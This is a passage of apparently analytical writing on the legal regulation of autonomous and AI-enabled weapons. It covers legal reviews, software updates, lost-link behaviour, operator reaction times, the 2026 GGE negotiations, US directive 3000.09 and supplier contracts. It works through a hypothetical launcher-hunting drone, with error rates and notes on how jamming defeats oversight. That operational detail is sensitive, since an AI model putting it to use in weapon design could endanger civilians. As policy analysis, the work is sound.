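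US reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The launcher drone would probably pass, since an army can direct it at lawful targets in an empty area. A commander would learn very little from a pass alone, though, because the same drone has an 11% chance of making a false match in one mission and is almost certain to make one in another.

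Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviewers of military AI to identify the conditions under which its use is lawful. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, likewise argues that a review can help inform commanders how to use it lawfully. For the drone, the legal opinion might allow flights of up to 30 minutes in dry weather, over roads with no more than 12 civilian vehicles an hour. A commander who wanted to fly it for six hours would need further legal advice.

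Reviewers may lack the evidence they need for such conditions because the manufacturer often holds the test data and the technical expertise, and may treat the data as a trade secret. The state still has the legal duty, so it has good reason to require access to the data in the purchase contract.

### Software that changes after the review

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a US symposium discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. An army at war may need to update the weapon's software within hours. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the Army's existing legal opinion no longer applies,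 and a central office has to write a new one. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with battlefield innovation.

One proposal is to let legal advisers in the field make the first review. Another is for headquarters to approve a basic system and leave later changes to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. A third is to set up a central board that fast-tracks urgent cases. There is also a proposal to define "substantial change" more strictly.

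The definition matters a great deal in their own example. An update that teaches the software to recognise tanks covered with tyres might also make it match farm lorries loaded with tyres. If the false-match rate rises from 2% to 5%, the risk in the 30-minute mission rises from 11% to 26%, although the weapon's purpose has not changed. A lawyer could not tell this from a description of the update. An army could keep several hundred test scenes, run each new version on them, and require a new legal review whenever a result falls outside what the first opinion assumed. Somebody would also have to think of including civilian lorries loaded with tyres.

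The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests borrowing two ideas that experts have proposed for cyber weapons, "software reviews" and operational legal reviews. With either, lawyers would review a version closer to the one soldiers are using.

The tyre example was a discussion exercise, and real reviews are hard to find in public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often US reviewers reject a weapon or attach conditions to it.

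On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could disrupt rigorous reviews. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and how the department would stop enemies from manipulating hastily fielded weapons. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the software, but 90 days is very little time to find out which existing tests have prevented accidents.

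### When communications fail

Jamming, hills or a broken antenna can cut the link to a weapon. Designers and planners have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if that happens, and each option carries a risk.

- **Continue.** The weapon carries on with its mission, so jamming doesn't defeat it, but nobody can veto a mistake. If the launcher drone loses its link five minutes into a half-hour search, five more civilian vehicles will pass, with about a 10% chance of a false match.
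- **Return.** The weapon flies back to a set place. This spares civilians in the search area, but an enemy can then protect every launcher with a jammer. The drone may also reveal the launch site or arrive armed above friendly troops.
- **Wait.** The weapon circles until the link recovers. It uses up fuel, the enemy has time to shoot it down, and an operator who reconnects after ten minutes has to work out afresh who is on the road. It also needs a second instruction for when the fuel runs low.
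- **Self-deactivate.** The weapon lands, crashes or destroys itself. Debris may hit people below, and a warhead that fails to explode can kill whoever finds it.

No single response to a lost link suits a whole flight. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching. If the drone hunting the launcher loses its link on the way, it could therefore follow its planned route with the warhead locked. If it loses the link during the search, it could leave the area. It could finish its dive if an operator has already confirmed the launcher and impact is seconds away.

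Boulanin and colleagues also advise planners to expect an enemy to cut the communications link deliberately, and to rely more on restricted targets and fail-safes where that is likely. These limits have to work on board the weapon. A geographic boundary that depends on satellite navigation may fail under the same jamming that cut the link, but an onboard clock will keep running and can still enforce a time limit.

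### A stop button that comes too late

Even with a good link, a stop command helps only if the operator recognises the mistake and the command arrives before the weapon hits. Suppose the launcher drone takes 20 seconds from match to impact. The video reaches the operator 2 seconds late. The operator, who is watching another drone, needs 10 seconds to notice the alert and 7 more to see that the "launcher" is a timber lorry. The command takes 2 seconds to travel back, so it arrives 21 seconds after the match, one second after the drone has hit the lorry.

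The operator spent 17 of those seconds noticing and understanding, so a quicker button would not have helped much. The display could shorten or lengthen that time. Trabucco suggests in the Modern War Institute article that an operator might react differently to "95 percent" certainty of an enemy than to a 5 percent chance of error, although the two mean the same thing. If the camera shows only the roof of the lorry, the operator may never see the mistake.

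Supervision also reduces the risk by a smaller proportion in a long mission. A supervisor who stops half of all wrong attacks would reduce the risk in the short mission from 11% to about 6%. In the six-hour mission, the same supervisor would reduce it only from 99.7% to 94%, because so many vehicles pass.

More supervisors would help, at a price. Boulanin and colleagues quote a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

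people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Murphy and Burke's formula requires three people for one drone with one payload, who can divide the work of watching the target, the surroundings and the machine. It requires 19 people for nine such drones, whereas the simplest fan-out calculation allowed one operator to run all nine. An army that buys drones because it is short of soldiers will not want to staff them this way, but the formula gives an idea of how much labour careful supervision takes.

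An army can also make the weapon wait before it strikes. If the drone had to circle for a minute after each match before diving, the operator would have had plenty of time to call off the attack on the lorry. A parked launcher would probably still be there after such a delay, but one that was driving away might escape.

### Reviewing the attack afterwards

A one-way drone destroys its own camera and computer, so it has to transmit the record of an attack before impact. Jamming may prevent this, in which case a second aircraft has to film the strike. Investigators would want to know which software version was on board, what limits the commander had set, what the drone matched to its target description, and whether the communications link was working.

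Reviewers should count the false matches that the operator vetoed as well as those that led to attacks. Otherwise an alert operator makes the software look more accurate than it is. If 12 of the first 200 civilian vehicles produced false matches, the rate would be 6%, three times what the legal opinion assumed. The commander should then stop the flights until testers find out why the rate is so high, and the lawyers should see the new figure.

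### Do tight limits remove the military advantage?

In the Modern War Institute article, Trabucco objects that requiring a person to authorise each attack "negates the added advantage of autonomous capabilities", because people decide more slowly than machines. This is a fair objection to requiring approval every time. But limits on area, time and target do not slow the weapon down, and how much they reduce its military usefulness depends on the mission.

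In some missions, limiting a weapon barely reduces its usefulness. A drone with last-mile targeting can still get through jamming when it may attack only the tank its pilot locked on to, which is about the tightest limit possible. A ship's gun loses little by engaging only fast objects on course for the ship. But if the gun were limited to one engagement, a second missile could sink the ship.

Limits are also easier to apply in empty surroundings. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude, but opposes them in close combat on the ground. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire that hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The story can be used both for and against human judgement,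 and Ramos concedes that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The distinction between open ocean and close ground combat is a stronger argument, and it agrees with the vehicle example, in which an emptier area reduced the risk more than a narrower profile did.

Armies have their own reasons to accept limits. Gallego warns that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to withdraw US access to its bases or airspace, and that an enemy might provoke an accident for that purpose. A commander also has to keep the weapon from attacking friendly troops, who may drive through the search area in lorries much like the enemy's.

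Limits on the drones reduce their effectiveness most against a mobile launcher hidden in farmland under heavy jamming. Finding it may take hours, and an enemy who learns that the drones search for 30 minutes can keep it under cover for longer than that. If the drones return whenever they lose their link, a jammer protects the launcher completely, but if they continue, they search without supervision among tractors and school buses. The army could send a crewed aircraft, use fibre-optic drones if the launcher is within reach of the cable, or wait until it moves to emptier ground. Each option takes time or puts soldiers at risk, and the launcher may go on firing at a town in the meantime.

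## What do states and international rules require?

No treaty sets how long the launcher drone may search, how many attacks it may make or whether an operator has to watch it. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks with the drone as they do to attacks with a rifle, and a state's own policy may add to them. Since 2017, the GGE has discussed whether states should agree on more specific rules. Its September 2026 report is the most progress it has made so far.

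### A text without legal force

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates therefore had to draft possible contents for an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be a treaty. The Chair revised the draft, known as the rolling text, between sessions. According to the Chair in a United Nations transcript, the group met formally for 30 days over three years. Because it worked by consensus, a single delegation from the convention's 128 parties could hold up any sentence. On the last day, 4 September, the Chair stopped the clock so that the talks could run past their deadline, and Human Rights Watch reports that they ended in the early hours of the 5th.

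According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that afternoon that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" only restates duties a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews holds it to that protocol's rules. Other delegations may not share this reading, so two states could accept the same "must" and disagree about whether it binds them.

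Many of the measures were recommendations from the start. The December 2025 draft listed testing, training and reviews of modified weapons as things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete that last phrase because it wants the text to become binding law (*Box IV*, 2026).

### What changed between December and September

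The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. The draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The right-hand column follows the Chair's presentation, Human Rights Watch's summary and Hankyoreh 21's comparison of the published report with a June 2026 draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
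| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Assessment before use | By a human, with due regard for ethics | Reference to ethics gone |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use prohibited | Clause gone |
| Limits on scale | Types of target, duration, area, number of engagements | Number of engagements gone |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
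| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Not among the reported deletions |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction already gone by July |
| Modified weapons | New review if targeting functions change significantly | Clause gone |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer, with narrow exceptions | Clause gone |
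| Predictability and explainability | No clause | Clause present in June, gone by September |

The December draft had no clause on predictability or explainability, the subject of the last row. Its nearest equivalent was a recommendation to test weapons and train people so that they understand what a weapon can and cannot do. By June the text also required states to be able to sufficiently predict, trust, trace and explain a weapon's operation, but that clause was later dropped. A weaker requirement remains in the adopted measures, which the Chair described as resting on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

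Hankyoreh 21 reported on the argument over this clause. On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that nobody knew what terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined them the next day. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey replied that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

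Pakistan was right about the wording, since the June draft called only for sufficient predictability. The complaint about explainability is stronger, because engineers often cannot explain why recognition software mistook a tractor for a tank. But that is no reason to drop traceability, because a drone can transmit its video, matches and software version even if nobody understands its neural network, and investigators need those records most when the software is hard to explain.

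The clause on effects prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not require foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required compliance with international law. Austria was baffled because the clause had long been in the draft and no delegation had objected to it before.

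If the United States was right that the clause was redundant, deleting it did not change the law. But Israel's objection reflects a disagreement about what the law is. Suppose a commander launches the drone on a wet day without knowing that its error rate is ten times higher in the rain. On Israel's account, the commander may have acted reasonably on the information available. Under the deleted clause, a lawyer would first have asked whether anyone knew how the drone performs in rain. But the clause applied only "as required by IHL", so it is hard to see how it could have demanded more than the law already does.

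The list that states agreed on no longer includes a limit on the number of engagements. This omission matters most in long missions. In the six-hour search, a cap of one attack cut the average number of wrong attacks from 5.8 to 1.0. Commanders can still set a cap, and the duty to take precautions may sometimes require them to.

Clauses were sometimes dropped because of disagreement over a verb. Under one paragraph, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He found no alternative and removed the paragraph. Austria, Brazil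 and Belgium regretted this but did not block the text.

It is less clear whether the clause on mission parameters survived. These are the conditions people set before launch, such as the area and the kind of target. Hankyoreh 21 lists the clause among the deletions. Yet on the final afternoon Turkey declared that paragraph 36(d) still allows a weapon to act autonomously within "mission parameters" that a person has approved beforehand. This suggests that the paragraph still covered mission parameters at that point. Either negotiators deleted the clause in the last few hours, or they reworded it so heavily that the magazine counted it as deleted. The difference matters for a munition that finds no radar in its assigned area and might extend the search into the next one.

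### The order of four words

Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep the phrase "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally applies to both nouns, rather than change it to "control and human judgement", in which it may apply only to "judgement". Hankyoreh 21 reports that they objected because the new order could be taken to mean that a machine exercises control without human involvement. Bonnie Docherty had foreseen this risk and, in a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked delegates to attach "human" to both words.

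Pakistan had explained a year earlier why the text needs both "judgement" and "control". Human judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on those decisions by starting or stopping the attack, or by changing its method or target. An operator with a stop button but no video can stop an attack but has little basis for judging whether to do so. A planner can judge an attack carefully before launching a munition that nobody can recall, but has no control after launch.

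According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States objects to the word "control" because it fears that a focus on technical control over machines will distract from the responsibility of commanders and operators. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Turkey accepted the final wording on the understanding that it sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

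The word order makes little difference for the launcher drone. A 30-minute timer is human control under either phrase, because a person set it and the software only enforces it. The choice of phrase matters more when a weapon's software extends its own search area as the battle moves. A state could then argue that the software supplies the control and that the commander supplied the judgement at launch. The clause on mission parameters addressed this case, so the argument would be easier to make if the clause is gone. Human Rights Watch still describes the report as affirming that the law requires "human control and judgment", so both sides can keep using their own version of the phrase.

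### Weapons the ICRC wants to prohibit

Most of the drafts' prohibitions covered weapons and attacks that IHL already forbids. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper sets out two ways it wants states to go further.

It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that they react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any others whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to acquire such weapons if armies develop them, and armed groups and criminals to misuse them.

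Its other proposal would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included a similar restriction, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

Under these rules an army could use the launcher drone, even though a strike would probably kill the launcher's crew, because the target profile describes a vehicle. The army could not send a drone to look for people carrying rifles, even in an empty desert. The rules would therefore allow an attack that kills four people in a vehicle but forbid one that kills a single sentry, which a critic may find strange. In the working paper, the ICRC bases its case mainly on the risk of error and misuse. A recogniser may be able to tell a launcher from a lorry by its shape, but a sentry who has decided to surrender may look much the same as before.

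### Who wants a treaty

Austria has pressed for binding rules. At the September preparatory meeting, it complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted states to use the adopted elements as the basis to start negotiating a protocol, which is a binding addition to the convention.

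Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wants each state to choose its form and methods. Russia accepts the phrase "human control", which the United States rejects, but both oppose a treaty.

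China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the convention and called for a next mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the result should be binding.

The United States told the GGE on 3 September that the draft balanced prohibitions and regulation well and that the remaining work was to state the law accurately. The Lieber Institute's article identifies three arguments in US statements: existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, fixed standards would put armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore those standards, and people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. American delegates also say that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission.

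That last point is a convincing argument against requiring a person to approve every attack, because a ship under missile attack may not have time for it. It is a much weaker argument against the December draft, which listed kinds of limit and left the numbers to commanders. If a rule requires a time limit but doesn't specify its length, commanders can set different limits for the ship's gun and the launcher drone.

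### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. Jurist reported that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

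On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support for a treaty is lower than the vote suggests, because the resolution asked for "an instrument", which could also be a set of voluntary guidelines.

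The conference ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, a day longer than planned. States considered two treaty proposals but adopted something less strict.

| Mandate | Time for talks | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by seven states | 25 days | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Proposal by Elmer Schialer of Peru, the committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
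| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument, binding or not |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections. The GGE will draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be a protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*'Killer robots'*, 2026).

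The new mandate is stronger than Austria had feared because it commits states to draft a text. But it leaves the text's legal force open, which may make the drafting harder. A government that could accept strict wording in voluntary guidelines will argue over every verb if the text might become a treaty. The Chair ran into this problem with "shall" and "should" in September, and his successor will face it for two years.

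States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer be bound by the consensus rule, but the United States and Russia, which stayed out of both those treaties, probably wouldn't join. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003, and Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

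### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

For now, national policies supply much of the detail. The best-known example is US directive 3000.09, which requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. American officials deliberately left the appropriate level undefined because they think it depends on the weapon, the mission and even the particular function within a weapon.

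The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. If it did, the directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons would have no weapons to apply to. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding whether to launch the weapon and where, for how long and against what targets it may operate. The weapon must be able to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input.

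The Lieber Institute's article goes further and describes the standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to intervene in the weapon's functions and override them when necessary. That is true of the directive's supervised weapons, but not of all the weapons it covers. The launcher drone could be designed to lose its link during the search and still meet the standard if senior officials judged the limits on its mission to be enough.

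In the United States, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for others when the military need is urgent.

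| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that strikes only the tank its pilot locked on to | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | No | Exception for local defence |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Drone that searches a district for launchers and attacks them | Yes | Autonomous, and no exception applies |

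Weapons in the first three rows must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing and legal review. The exceptions make sense as a rough ranking of risk, since a gun that only engages fast objects approaching a ship will rarely encounter civilian vehicles. They also give developers a reason to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous. A drone whose software could choose targets by itself needs no senior review if its makers design it to strike only what an operator has selected. If a later update removed that restriction, the department would have to treat the drone as a new autonomous weapon, but somebody would first have to notice the change.

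President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, one day before the GGE adopted its report, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A review is also due every year, so the American standard may change several times before the GGE finishes its new instrument in 2028.

### What a supplier's contract can control

A company that sells AI to a military can write its own limits into the contract, as Anthropic did with its ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the Pentagon opposed extra contractual limits on such weapons and on mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that refers to the government's existing policy requirements for human control.

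The launcher drone would be treated differently under these three formulas. Under "any lawful use", the army could build a model into the drone, because no treaty or American law forbids autonomous weapons as such. Under a contract that refers to existing policy, the army could do so if the drone passed the senior review. The effect of a later policy change would depend on whether the contract fixes a particular version, which matters because the directive is now due for annual revision. A ban like Anthropic's would exclude the drone regardless of the directive.

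Even a strict ban depends on how its terms are defined. The American definition and the GGE's can classify the same drone differently, so a contract that bans "fully autonomous" weapons without saying which definition applies lets both sides claim they have kept to it. The army might use the model to write the drone's recognition software or label its training pictures, and then fly the drone without the model on board. Whether that counts as using the model "in" a weapon also depends on the contract's wording.

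A supplier's ability to enforce its contract with an army depends on where the model runs. If the army sends its requests to the supplier's servers, the supplier can keep records, block some requests and cut off access. If the army runs a copy on its own closed network, the supplier may not see how it is used and may learn of a breach only from news reports. It could sue or end the contract, but only after the attack. Its strongest form of control is probably to refuse beforehand to adapt a model for a weapon, though the army may find another company that will.

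The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to such terms. Voters did not choose the managers of an AI company, who may know little about a particular operation, and no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its software during a war. But a manufacturer that doubts its product is reliable enough for some use has good reason not to sell it for that use, as the seller of an aircraft engine would. Even so, a contract is not a good substitute for public rules, because the parties can keep the terms secret and change them without asking anybody else. A contract about Claude also does not bind the other developers who make the small recognisers that steer most attack drones.

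## Are AI-enabled weapons a different kind of weapon?

A rule that applies only to AI-enabled weapons, whether in a treaty or a supplier's contract, needs a reason to treat them differently from mines or artillery. People who call these weapons fundamentally new may mean that they work differently, that the law should treat them as a separate category, or that they change what people decide in an attack. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

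### Mechanism, law and human decisions

A drone with last-mile targeting uses image-tracking software to steer through jamming. This mechanism is new, but it changes human decisions very little because the pilot still picks the target. Harpy uses an older mechanism, only comparing radar signals with a stored library, but it changes human decisions more because nobody decides which radar it will hit. An AI-generated target list may lead to a strike with an ordinary bomb, in which case the weapon is the same as before but the officer is approving a target that software proposed. The law of armed conflict applies to all three attacks.

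In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Horowitz also separates the question of whether autonomous weapons would be more effective than others from whether their nature raises moral questions. A drone could hit the right vehicle more often than a human pilot and still be objectionable for some other reason.

The label "AI" also covers too much to define a single kind of weapon. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military AI system will not always apply to another. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Engines changed war a great deal, but weapons with engines are too varied to count as one kind of weapon.

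### The case for continuity

The lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013) distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of weapons. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) applies this distinction to autonomous weapons. Some conceivable ones would be unlawful in themselves, but with others only certain uses would be unlawful. For example, if a drone cannot tell a launcher from a timber lorry, using it might be lawful in a desert without lorries but unlawful beside a sawmill.

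Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, likewise reject a blanket ban and prefer to evaluate each weapon under existing law. In an earlier article with Daniel Reisner, they argued that it makes no real difference whether a person or a machine does the fighting, and that what matters is how well the law is followed.

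Older weapons give some support to the view that AI-enabled weapons are not a different kind of weapon. Armies have laid mines without knowing who would set them off and shelled woods without knowing who was in them. Dozens of countries have defensive systems that can fire without a person approving each shot. According to Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the US Navy's Aegis system, working with Phalanx guns, has a mode that presumes the operators are incapacitated and identifies and engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself.

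On this account, people still make the important choices. The drone's commander decides that it should attack launchers along a particular road for the next half hour. An artillery officer firing on a wood makes similar choices, and knows no more about the individual targets inside it than the drone's commander knows about the individual launchers.

Diplomats have so far largely taken the same view of the law. According to the Lieber Institute's *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, the GGE's final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. But the same law can apply to two weapons and be much harder to follow with one of them. The historical examples also show only that each feature of the new weapons has appeared in some older weapon.

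### Four arguments for a difference

A mine, an artillery barrage and a homing missile fired at a chosen ship are useful test cases because people have used all three for decades.

The commander doesn't know which object the launcher drone will strike, or exactly when or where. A soldier who lays a mine knows where it will go off, but not when or who will set it off. An artillery officer knows the time and approximate place of the strike, though perhaps not who is there, and the missile's crew know which ship they are targeting.

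Older weapons also involved these uncertainties, but a weapon that searches for its target combines them all. Multiplying the area in which a weapon may strike by the time during which it may do so gives a rough comparison of the amounts. A five-minute barrage on a field 300 metres square comes to 0.45 square-kilometre-minutes. A mine that anyone within one square metre can set off for 20 years comes to about 10.5. The radar hunt, which covers 100 square kilometres for 30 minutes, comes to 3,000, about the same as 285 such mines.

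This number measures opportunity rather than harm, since the barrage endangers everyone in the field, while the munition ignores anything that doesn't transmit a matching signal. The munition needs no AI to find radars, so this argument distinguishes weapons that search for targets from weapons that don't. AI matters because it lets armies use searching weapons against vehicles that transmit no signal and are near civilians.

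*Software determines what counts as a target.* A mine reacts to a weight that an engineer chose, and a shell doesn't react to any feature of its victim. A homing missile may need to tell an exhaust from a flare, but normally only after its crew have chosen which aircraft to attack. The software in the drone that searches for launchers determines whether an object is a launcher, using criteria produced by training.

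The commander approved an attack on launchers, but the drone attacks whatever its software classifies as a launcher. That may include a timber lorry, and nobody could discover this by reading the criteria. Those who see AI-enabled weapons as continuous with older ones can reply that the software merely applies the commander's judgement that launchers are lawful targets. That reply does not address the possible mismatch between what the commander approved and what the drone attacks, so this argument for a difference still holds. It is also the argument that depends most on AI.

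The case for calling AI-enabled weapons a different kind of weapon would be stronger if they kept learning after launch. The maker of the SPICE-250 guided bomb says the bomb learns the characteristics of its targets before a strike. Sari warns that if such software changed its own target profile or threshold, it would be hard to tell whether the software was applying people's definition of a target or making a new one.

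Older weapons, like AI-enabled ones, repeat errors across every copy. If one pressure mine detonates under a school bus, others of the same type will too, and a decoy that fools one homing missile will probably fool the rest. A wrong coordinate misdirects a whole barrage, but the next barrage uses a new coordinate.

Trained software makes such errors harder to foresee. Suppose 100 gunners each see a timber lorry one morning, and each has an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. On average two of them will, and the chance that ten or more will is about 1 in 29,000. Now suppose 100 drones with identical software see the same model of lorry, and on 2% of mornings the light causes that software to classify it as a launcher. The average is still two mistakes a morning, but on the mornings when the light has this effect, all 100 drones misidentify the lorry.

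Anyone can predict that a pressure mine will explode if a bus drives over it, but an army might fly AI-enabled drones for weeks before they failed seriously. Crootof quotes Scharre's term "damage potential", meaning the harm a failing system could do before an operator could correct it. For a single mine, that harm is one explosion, while for 100 drones without a communications link it could be 100 strikes. However, a single update can correct every drone, whereas the army would have to retrain 100 gunners.

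Another argument for treating AI-enabled weapons as different is that they let one person start many attacks. A single order can already fire 500 shells or scatter hundreds of mines, but it could not easily start separate attacks on 500 vehicles across a district, because somebody had to find each vehicle. At ten minutes apiece, that would take 83 hours of work, and each person involved would have a chance to notice a mistake. Software removes most of that labour, so this argument also holds. It applies equally to software that only proposes targets, if one officer can approve hundreds of them in a shift.

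| Argument | Mine | Artillery barrage | Missile fired at a chosen ship | Does the argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown targets | Victim and time unknown, place known | Victims may be unknown, time and place known | Ship known | Yes, for weapons that search, with or without AI |
| Software judges what is a target | Fixed weight | No judgement | Sorts signals after the crew choose | Yes, for trained software |
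| Repeated errors | Yes, but predictable | Within one barrage | Yes, for example with decoys | Partly, because the errors are harder to foresee |
| Many attacks by one person | Many explosions, at places people chose | Many shells, in one area | Usually one target per launch | Yes, including for target lists |

### What does it mean to "select" a target?

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the word "select", yet Sari finds no accepted account of what selecting means. Suppose the drone sent to hunt launchers finds one on the road and destroys it. On one reading, the commander and the drone selected the target together, because the commander chose launchers as the type of target and the drone found one. On a narrower reading, only the drone selected it.

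Military practice favours the broader reading of "selection" as the whole process of narrowing down targets. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff nominate possible targets, gather information about them, check the quality of the intelligence and confirm that each target is lawful. They then rank the targets, the commander approves a list, and whoever carries out the attack must positively identify the target before firing. Autonomous weapons take over a few steps near the end of this process. Sari argues that no deployed weapon could yet do all of it, because it would need close to the computing power and access to intelligence of a headquarters.

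Sari says a mine doesn't select targets, because it compares nothing and only reacts. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, also excludes mines, by defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets using "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints", whereas a mine just responds to a preset trigger. Mines are autonomous on the looser reading, which counts any weapon that attacks without further action by an operator.

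The narrower distinction is less sharp than it looks. A drone that dives on the first object to score above 0.9 also responds to a preset trigger, and it doesn't compare candidates. It differs from a mine because it searches for its target and has a far more complicated trigger. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a sea mine that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at them, was somewhere in between.

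The GGE changed its wording several times. In 2019 it referred to the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. A draft of November 2024 used "identify and/or select", and one of May 2025 dropped "identify" because the Chair thought that "select" included it. "Identify" was back by December 2025. The report adopted in September 2026 requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage a target.

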